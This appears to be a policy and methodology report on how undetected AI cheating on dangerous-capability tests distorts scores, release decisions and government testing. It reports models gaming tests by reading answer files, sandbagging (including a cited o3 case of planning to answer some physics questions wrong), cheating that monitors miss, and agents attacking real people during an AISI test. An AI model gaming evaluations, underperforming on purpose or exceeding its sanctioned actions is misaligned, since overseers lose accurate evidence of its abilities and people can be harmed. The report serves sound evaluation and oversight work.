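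An example with invented numbers shows how the same runs can put a model's score on either side of a threshold. A developer has decided to restrict any model that can pass at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The scorer records 57 passes in 100 runs of its new model. Reviewers find cheating in 16 of those runs, 12 scored as passes and four as failures. They miss cheating in three other passes.

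| Treatment of the 16 detected runs | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Left as the scorer marked them | 57 / 100 = 57% | Restrict |
| Discarded | 45 / 84 = 54% | Restrict |
| Counted as failures | 45 / 100 = 45% | Release |

The right decision depends on how many of the 19 cheated runs the model would have passed honestly, and evaluators may not be able to tell from the transcripts. The model has 42 clean passes, so it needs eight more to reach the threshold. If it would have passed ten of the 19, its fair score is 52%, and releasing it would miss a danger. If it would have passed only four, its fair score is 46%, and restricting it would be a false alarm.

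Chance also affects the score. With 100 independent runs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so even if the model had never cheated, a measured 45% would be weak evidence that its true rate was below 50%. The developer could allow for this by restricting any model that scores 40% or more. All three counting rules would then lead to the same decision here, but the developer would also restrict more models whose true rate is below 50%.

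### Is it safer to overstate danger?

Many people would rather restrict a harmless model than release a dangerous one. The first mistake loses the developer money and deprives its customers of a useful product, but the second may kill people. On this view, undetected cheating in a test for dangerous capabilities is a fairly benign fault, because it makes everyone more careful.

The argument can be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

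p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 1%. The objection is therefore right that the two errors deserve different weights. This justifies acting on weak evidence of danger, but the developer still needs a sound estimate of p. A low threshold applies the same caution to every model, and outsiders can see how much it adds. Undetected cheating also adds caution by inflating scores, but the amount is unknown and is largest for the models that cheat most successfully.

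Needless restrictions also do harm. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the measures that were very costly to Anthropic commercially. He says the company adopted them partly because of worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biology. If a result like that came from a shortcut, the company would bear the same commercial cost for less benefit, and biologists with harmless questions would still run into the filters.

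False alarms may also make people take later warnings less seriously. If one of ten models has a dangerous ability, and a test flags it along with three harmless models that cheated, three of the four warnings are false. An official who has seen several false warnings may hesitate to act on a real one. This is a guess about how people would react, but a developer that wants others to act on its warnings has good reason to keep them accurate.

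Overstated scores can also cause evaluators to miss a danger, because they leave less room for later scores to rise. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that further improvement barely shows. If one model passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and 35 by cheating, and its successor passes 90 honestly and five by cheating, both score 95, even though the successor can do 50% more tasks without cheating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains in capability. There is no sign that cheating caused this, but cheating would make a test saturate sooner.

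The objection fails completely when a high score is a reason to trust a model with work. A developer might test whether a model can find flaws in safety-critical code before letting it review that code. If the model passed by reading an answer file, the developer would rely on a poor reviewer and might remove a better one. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety and security research, where success is hard to verify, and in cyber operations and military decisions, where an unintended action may do serious harm.

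A developer may take a high score on AI research tasks as a warning that its model could speed up AI development dangerously, and also as a reason to hand safety research to that model. An inflated score would make the developer too cautious about the danger and not cautious enough about relying on the model for safety research.

### Sandbagging

A model that cheats is trying to pass the test, unlike one that sandbags, which deliberately performs worse than it can, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits a badly specified objective, from evaluation gaming, in which a model strategically manipulates its performance during safety tests.

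Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer some incorrectly, which would have lowered its score. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. Anyone who saw only those answers would not have known that it had considered underperforming.

The methods for dealing with cheating do little about sandbagging. Closing shortcuts can't make a model try harder, and reviewers who check only passed runs will miss deliberate failures. They have to read failed runs too, where a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. Cheating and sandbagging also share some warning signs. If a model fails easy tasks and passes hard ones, it may have cheated on the hard ones or sandbagged on the easy ones.

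A model that cheats on a task is probably not sandbagging on it, since cheating seems aimed at passing. The model could still sandbag on another test. Training mostly rewards success, but a dangerous-capability test may be the one place where a model predicts that success will count against it. Evaluators therefore can't use a high cheating rate on coding tasks to rule out sandbagging on a weapons test.

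METR had some protection against underestimating GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities when it tested the model. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, where a plan to underperform might be visible, and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer built-in refusals.

### How METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable score

METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so it could not rely on the measurement. METR still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI R&D possible. It also judged the model to be below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

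METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. The argument works only if those systems were themselves well short of the threshold, which METR did not state.

Cheating doesn't necessarily undermine this reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on most of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, so its scores elsewhere may have been inflated too. But if inflated scores showed no large improvement, the model's ability without cheating probably hadn't improved much. This doesn't hold if OpenAI counted cheated runs as failures, because that would have lowered the scores. METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks, give the scores or explain how OpenAI treated cheating, so readers can't check whether this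 applies.

The trend in METR's time horizons is good evidence against its highest estimate. Newsroom America reports that time horizons in METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, going from METR's lowest estimate to its highest would take about 18 months. A single release could jump that far, but METR had reason to think the high estimate more likely came from counting exploits as successes.

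A trend is much less useful for ruling out a sudden jump, though, and evaluators test each new model partly to find out whether one has happened. Trends can also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later finding that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Over the eight months to June 2026, a doubled pace would have put models about eight months ahead of the old trend, with a range from about two months to 16. METR may have accounted for this acceleration in June, but its summary doesn't say which trend it used.

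Comparing each model with the one before can also miss gradual progress toward a threshold. If every release is only slightly better than the last, an evaluator could truthfully call each one "not significantly beyond the state of the art" until one crosses the threshold. To prevent this, somebody has to check regularly how far the best existing models are from the threshold.

Later evidence offers some support for METR's conclusion. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful. People judged the results, so the models had no automatic scorer to exploit. Designing evaluations is only one part of AI research, but a model that could automate all AI research should presumably have produced at least one useful design.

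METR (2026) had used later evidence in a similar way in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR found too small and poorly framed, and had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, suggested that the model couldn't automate R&D. Some of that evidence existed only because the model had been in public use, so it could not have informed the release decision.

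METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol was probably right, mainly because the model was far enough from the threshold that rough evidence was sufficient. The same evidence would not be sufficient for a model close to the threshold, and some of it came from the company whose product METR was assessing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgement on difficult questions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The June summary falls short of the standard she proposes.

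Evaluators do not always decide which evidence gets published. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take its word.

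### When low risk depends on limited ability

METR relied even more on capability in its October review of another part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. That was up from "very low" in February, an increase SiliconANGLE says Anthropic attributed to recent security incidents involving its models.

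*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Mowshowitz's summary is that the review questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

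The reasoning is easier to follow as a rough product:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model attempts it × chance it is able to succeed × chance the safeguards fail

The product is small if any one of the three factors is small. If evaluators can't show that a model is well aligned or that the safeguards work, they have to rely on the middle factor, the model's ability, being small. In an invented example, if that factor is 1% and the other two are both 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.25%. If the evaluators have underestimated the model and the factor is really 10%, the chance is 2.5%, ten times their estimate.

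When the argument for releasing a model is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a score that is too high is less harmful than one that is too low. If the model looks too weak even with some cheated passes in its score, its honest ability is probably lower still. The errors that matter are those that hide ability, including sandbagging, missing tools, and counting cheated runs as failures when the model could have passed honestly. An evaluator who corrects for cheating too harshly could therefore make the safety argument look stronger than it is.

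Anthropic's case depends on the same thing. The first claim in its *Risk Report* is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

A saturated test, in which the model passes nearly every task, shows only the minimum the model can do. An argument for release based on limited ability needs an upper limit, and finding one requires tasks that the model fails despite trying its best with suitable tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

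METR had given the same reason in June for testing GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities before its alignment. It considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, and expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even a perfectly accurate capability score can't show that the risk is low, so any claim that it is low has to rest on evidence about alignment and safeguards.

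## What undetected cheating would mean for government testing

A distorted score can lead a developer to make a bad decision about one model. The same error in a government institute's results could affect more decisions, because the institute passes them to ministers, other agencies and other countries, and developers use them too. This harm is hypothetical, since AISI knows of no uncorrected passes obtained by cheating in its published results, but it matters because governments now rely heavily on these tests.

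### Who tests models, and by what right

AISI still depends on developers' goodwill for access to new models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. But because of that goodwill, AISI is a trusted testing partner and can have developers switch off their cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) to see what a model can do without them.

The US government does some of its AI testing openly and some in secret. The open testing is the work of CAISI, the NIST centre that searched its own logs for cheating. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still publishes draft methods for comment. The most recent, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers measuring how much AI helps people do things.

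The secret testing is based on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order directs a small group of national security officials to build classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to any model that meets it, before they release the model to selected "trusted partners". Taking part is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

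NIST has published a definition of cheating, examples and recommended practices, but these are only advice, and outsiders can't tell whether the classified tests follow them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but not released it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. The public doesn't know whether the NSA would count a stolen answer in one of these tests as a pass.

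A decent argument for some secrecy is that state evaluators can draw on national security information that others don't have, as AISI wrote in 2024. But secrecy shuts out the people who have found many of the faults in public benchmarks. The Federation of American Scientists objects in particular that the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake.

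The law is stronger in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information and access, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models don't need its approval before release. The Act's code of practice also requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. A score inflated by cheating would presumably fail the requirement for internal validity, so a company that reported one could have a legal problem.

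### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that the US should go first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations.

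The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days. An evaluator that gets a model for only a week or two before launch could lose its whole chance to test in that time.

The episode also suggests that "voluntary" cooperation can involve government pressure. The White House made a request, and Anthropic appears to have complied. The companies had reason to take the request seriously, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. Conner calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. The British institute depends on the companies' goodwill, so it also depends on the US government's.

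### The wrong level in a minister's briefing

The UK government says it uses AISI's findings in policy decisions and in its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. If AISI told ministers that a model could take over a company network by itself, when the model had in fact found the flag on a badly secured test server, they might rush to issue warnings and fund network defence.

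Because AI improves so quickly, overstating a model's abilities often means the government prepares too early. AISI estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If cheating made a model's task length look twice as long as it was, ministers would act about eight months too soon. Acting early would cost money, but much of it would go on defences the country would need anyway.

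Misjudging which ability a model has is worse, because time doesn't correct the error. If a model passed code-breaking tasks by attacking the machine that hosted them, officials who saw only the score might rush to replace their encryption without improving the security of their servers.

Government departments also buy AI models, so an inflated score could mislead them as well as developers. A department might then rely too heavily on a model to check public systems for flaws.

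### Comparisons between models

Governments compare models with each other as well as with fixed capability levels. In July, AISI reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Officials can use a figure like that to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

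The estimate is sensitive to cheating. For a test that measures the length of task a model can complete, the error in months is:

error in the gap = doubling time × log₂(inflation factor)

If undetected cheating made the closed models' task lengths look 20% too long, and lengths doubled every eight months, the gap between closed and open models would look about two months wider than it is. If only the open models' results were inflated by that much, the gap would look about two months too narrow. Two months is a large error for a gap of four to seven months. If both groups' task lengths were inflated by the same percentage, the errors would cancel out. The error therefore depends on which models cheated, which is one more reason to know each model's cheating rate and not just the average.

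The same inflation matters less when progress is faster. If the doubling time were four months, the error would be about one month. AISI has found that the doubling time is getting shorter.

### Trend lines

Many charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* use step lines to show the best score so far. These lines can't go down, so an inflated score remains the best score until a later model beats it.

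Suppose four successive models have honest scores of 50%, 54%, 58% and 62%. If undetected cheating raises the second model's score by ten points, a chart of the best score to date would read 50%, 64%, 64%, 64%. An official would see a sudden jump followed by no progress, although each model improved on the last by four points. The best score is also the most likely to contain an upward error, because such errors help a model reach the top. Error bars wouldn't reveal the problem, since they reflect variation between runs and tasks and are calculated with cheated passes counted as real ones.

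Undetected cheating distorts a measured growth rate only if the amount of inflation changes over time. If every model's task length looks 50% too long, the trend line is too high, but the doubling time is still correct. But suppose honest task lengths double every eight months for two years while the inflation factor rises from 1 to 1.5. The measured length then grows twelvefold instead of eightfold, and the measured doubling time is 6.7 months. If the factor instead falls from 1.5 to 1, because newer models cheat less or evaluators catch more cheating, the measured doubling time is 9.9 months.

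Part of an apparent acceleration in AISI's hacking results could in principle come from a rise in undetected cheating. There is no evidence of this, and AISI reviewed the transcripts. AISI could test the possibility by running its current monitor over the older transcripts and redrawing the trend line. It also warns that it may underestimate how much models can do, so its charts could understate capabilities as well as overstate them.

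### When several countries share the same mistake

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's testing software, as do independent evaluators, including some in the US. AISI has published much of the rest of its method in a playbook, which it invites other organisations to use as a plan for "building their own AISI". The institutes also test together. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which the UK, Singapore and Japan led members of the network in testing agents on fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

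If a shared task exposed its answer to the model, every institute that ran it could record the same cheated passes. Ministers in several countries would then reasonably take the matching results as confirmation. Sharing a detection method creates a similar problem. Two institutes that each miss 20% of cheated passes will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but they could both miss the same 20% if they use the same monitor with the same instructions.

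Institutes should still share testing tools. A repair spreads through shared software as easily as a fault does, and more people look at the code. Small institutes would also make many mistakes if each had to build everything from scratch. But at least one institute should check any important result with different tasks and a different way of finding cheating, because two runs of the same faulty test shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

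### When time runs out

AISI worries about the pressure on evaluators to work quickly, and a rough calculation shows why. At 40 minutes a transcript, one person would need 317 hours, or about eight working weeks, to read a single model's 475 runs from the July analysis. To finish in a week, AISI would need eight people working on it full-time. An LLM monitor reduces the reading, but someone still has to check the transcripts it flags and a sample of those it clears.

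Repairing a faulty task takes longer still. METR says a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so repeating one after finding a leak would bring the total to at least two to four weeks, plus repair time. The American framework allows 30 days at most, and some outside testers now get only days.

A late result can still lead a developer to tighten its safeguards, and it can give network defenders some warning. But it won't change a decision the developer has already made, and for an open-weight model it may change very little, since nobody can recall the copies.

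AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises sensible advice from France's national evaluation institute for evaluators in this position. Before testing, they should work out what decision the result will inform and which results would change the next step. If ministers only need to know whether a model can carry out a certain attack, reviewers can start with the few runs that completed it. Reading one of those runs in full and finding no cheating is enough to answer the question, even if hundreds of other transcripts are unread.

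A success rate needs more reading, but the evaluator can report a range if it has to stop early. Suppose a model passes 300 of 475 runs, and by the deadline reviewers have read 190 of those passes, clearing 180 and finding cheating in ten. The other 110 are unread. The solve rate is then between 38%, if the model cheated in all of the unread passes, and 61%, if it cheated in none. If the reviewers chose which passes to read at random, they can do better than that, because about six of the unread passes should also be cheated, which gives an estimate of about 60%. It makes sense to read the most important passes first and the rest in random order, so that the work done so far is useful whenever the deadline comes. (All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise cheating when they see it.)

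When even the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator can withhold the score. METR came close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol, when it published three estimates and endorsed none of them. A busy official may take a missing score to mean that there is nothing to worry about, so an evaluator that withholds one should say so, explain why, and report what it could confirm.

AISI can also ask the developer to delay the launch. It has no power to insist, so a request would be most effective if the two had agreed in advance what would trigger it, such as reviewers finding cheating in more than a fifth of the passes on the hardest tasks. Otherwise they would start arguing about a delay in the last days before the launch, when the company has the most to lose by agreeing.

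### What developers control

Much of the evidence that evaluators need, such as the raw reasoning, belongs to the company whose model they are testing. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. In the *Terminal Wrench* experiments, a monitor missed about three times as much cheating without the reasoning as with it, so a developer that withholds reasoning could unintentionally conceal a lot of cheating.

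Evaluators also depend on the developer to provide a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, and they have to trust the developer to run the model properly. NAAIMES warns in its guidance that a model can perform worse because of how the provider serves it, and that overall scores may not reveal this. It suggests comparing results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. That is a reasonable way to check for serving problems, but it could mislead an evaluator about cheating. If the developer's score includes cheated passes and the evaluator has removed them, the evaluator's result will be lower and will look like the faulty one.

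Internal evidence, such as training records and reports of past misbehaviour, is harder to get and usually comes with conditions. These can limit what an evaluator publishes, and so what other scientists can check, as METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic shows. A government institute with similar agreements would face the same limits. It may also have to keep its own tasks secret, as AISI does with the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

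Companies do have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators deeper access. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, on the risks and identified which ones come with each type of access. In AISI's July incident, agents attacked real people during a test with the developers' filters switched off.

One answer is to give a few trusted outside auditors secure access to confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes such audits at four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that should hold up even against deception. This would deal with a company that hides evidence, but it wouldn't help much with a shortcut that nobody at the company has recognised either.

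### The audit of AISI's past evaluations

After the July incident, AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also said it planned to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still discussing the scope. AISI has since published its investigation of why Claude Mythos 5 behaved as it did and described its new security measures, but as of late November its blog index listed no outcome from the audit.

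The audit concerns unsanctioned actions like those in July, such as attacks on outsiders, so it might miss a model that quietly copied a flag from a web page. But much of the work in such an audit is collecting old transcripts and getting people to read them. AISI could ask the same reviewers to look for cheated passes, and then say whether any published score had changed. Even an audit that found nothing would be informative if AISI said how many transcripts it had searched and what share of planted cases the reviewers had caught. AISI should also say which evaluations it left out, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident by leaving some out.

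### Publishing the counts

The easiest remedy is to publish every score with the number of clean and cheated passes and failures, and the rule for scoring cheated runs. An entry might read: 475 runs, 240 clean passes, 187 clean failures, 20 cheated passes, 28 cheated failures, cheating counted as failure. The score is 51%, and readers can work out that it would have been between 51% and 61% if the model had not cheated in the 48 runs where cheating was detected. The evaluator would also report how many transcripts people had read and how much cheating its monitor misses.

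Publishing these numbers would fit the advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, that evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. The institute accepts that evaluators should hold back details that could help an attacker or leak the answers, but a table of counts reveals nothing about the tasks and contains no such details.

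Publishing the totals could tempt a developer to improve its figure by training its model to evade the monitor. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's details private.

### A second review

A published count is only as reliable as the review behind it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that already do classified work for the US government, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors in the American process. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation accepts that another step would take more time, which evaluators are short of.

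Before release, a second review by an outside team could cover only the passes that decide the result, with a random sample of the rest checked afterwards. Corrections from the sample would come too late for that model, but they would show how often the first review goes wrong, and so how much to trust such reviews in future.

Who chooses the second reviewer also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or give to assessors they have picked, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This is somewhat overstated, since AISI designs its own tests with public money, though it too has to be invited by companies. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the national accreditation service could certify testing firms.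 That would widen the pool of reviewers, provided that firms had to show they can find cheating before being certified.

### Common standards

NAAIMES completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance describes cheating, such as searching for answers online or disabling tests that fail, as a common problem. It recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, sandboxing carefully, and using LLM monitors that have been checked against human judgement. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs, report their uncertainty, document any fault they find and decide whether to rerun the affected part.

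That advice is good, but it has gaps where AISI found cheating. The network excluded tests of agents, though it says many of the same practices apply to them, and it didn't cover how to interpret results. It doesn't say how to count a cheated run or ask evaluators to publish a cheating rate. Evaluators can also keep logs without letting anyone else read them. AISI says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, so a counting rule would fit naturally there.

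In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices it considers most urgent for developers. AISI said it was not seeking to mandate anything, but hoped that agreed practices could later inform formal standards. It also noted that risks now appear earlier, during development. If so, a developer may rely on an inflated internal score months before AISI sees the model, and a standard that applied only to pre-release tests would not cover that score.

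### Voluntary or compulsory?

The case for voluntary testing is better than it may look after September. Cooperation has given AISI things a law might not have specified, including models with their filters removed. A company that fears a penalty may hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer the questions. Testing methods also change quickly. A law written two years ago might have required tasks that models may since have learned to pass by looking up the answers.

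Developers give access voluntarily, so they can limit it or withdraw it at any time. A company with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. An institute that depends on developers for future access may also hesitate to withhold a score or ask for a delay, even if nobody threatens it. There is no sign that AISI has softened a result for this reason, but readers have no good way to check.

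Governments are already starting to place some requirements on AI developers. The Trump administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. California has a transparency law for frontier AI, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how the state applies it will affect policy well beyond California. Neither the reporting requirement nor the California law gives a government evaluator the right to test a model before release.

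Compulsory testing would also make undetected cheating more harmful. If a model had to score below a certain level before its developer could sell it, a single shortcut could raise a harmless model's score enough to keep it off the market, and lawyers would argue over which runs counted. Lawmakers therefore have reason to be careful about what they make compulsory. The law could give evaluators the right to see a model's raw reasoning, to test a version without safeguards and to take a minimum number of weeks. These rights would help them find cheating without writing any score into law. In return, evaluators would have to publish the four counts, but they could still change their tasks and methods as models changed.

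This looks like the best combination, but a British law would have limited power. If it made testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, a developer could release the model there later or not at all. And if the White House again asked American companies to hold their models back, a British right of access would mean they had to answer to two governments.
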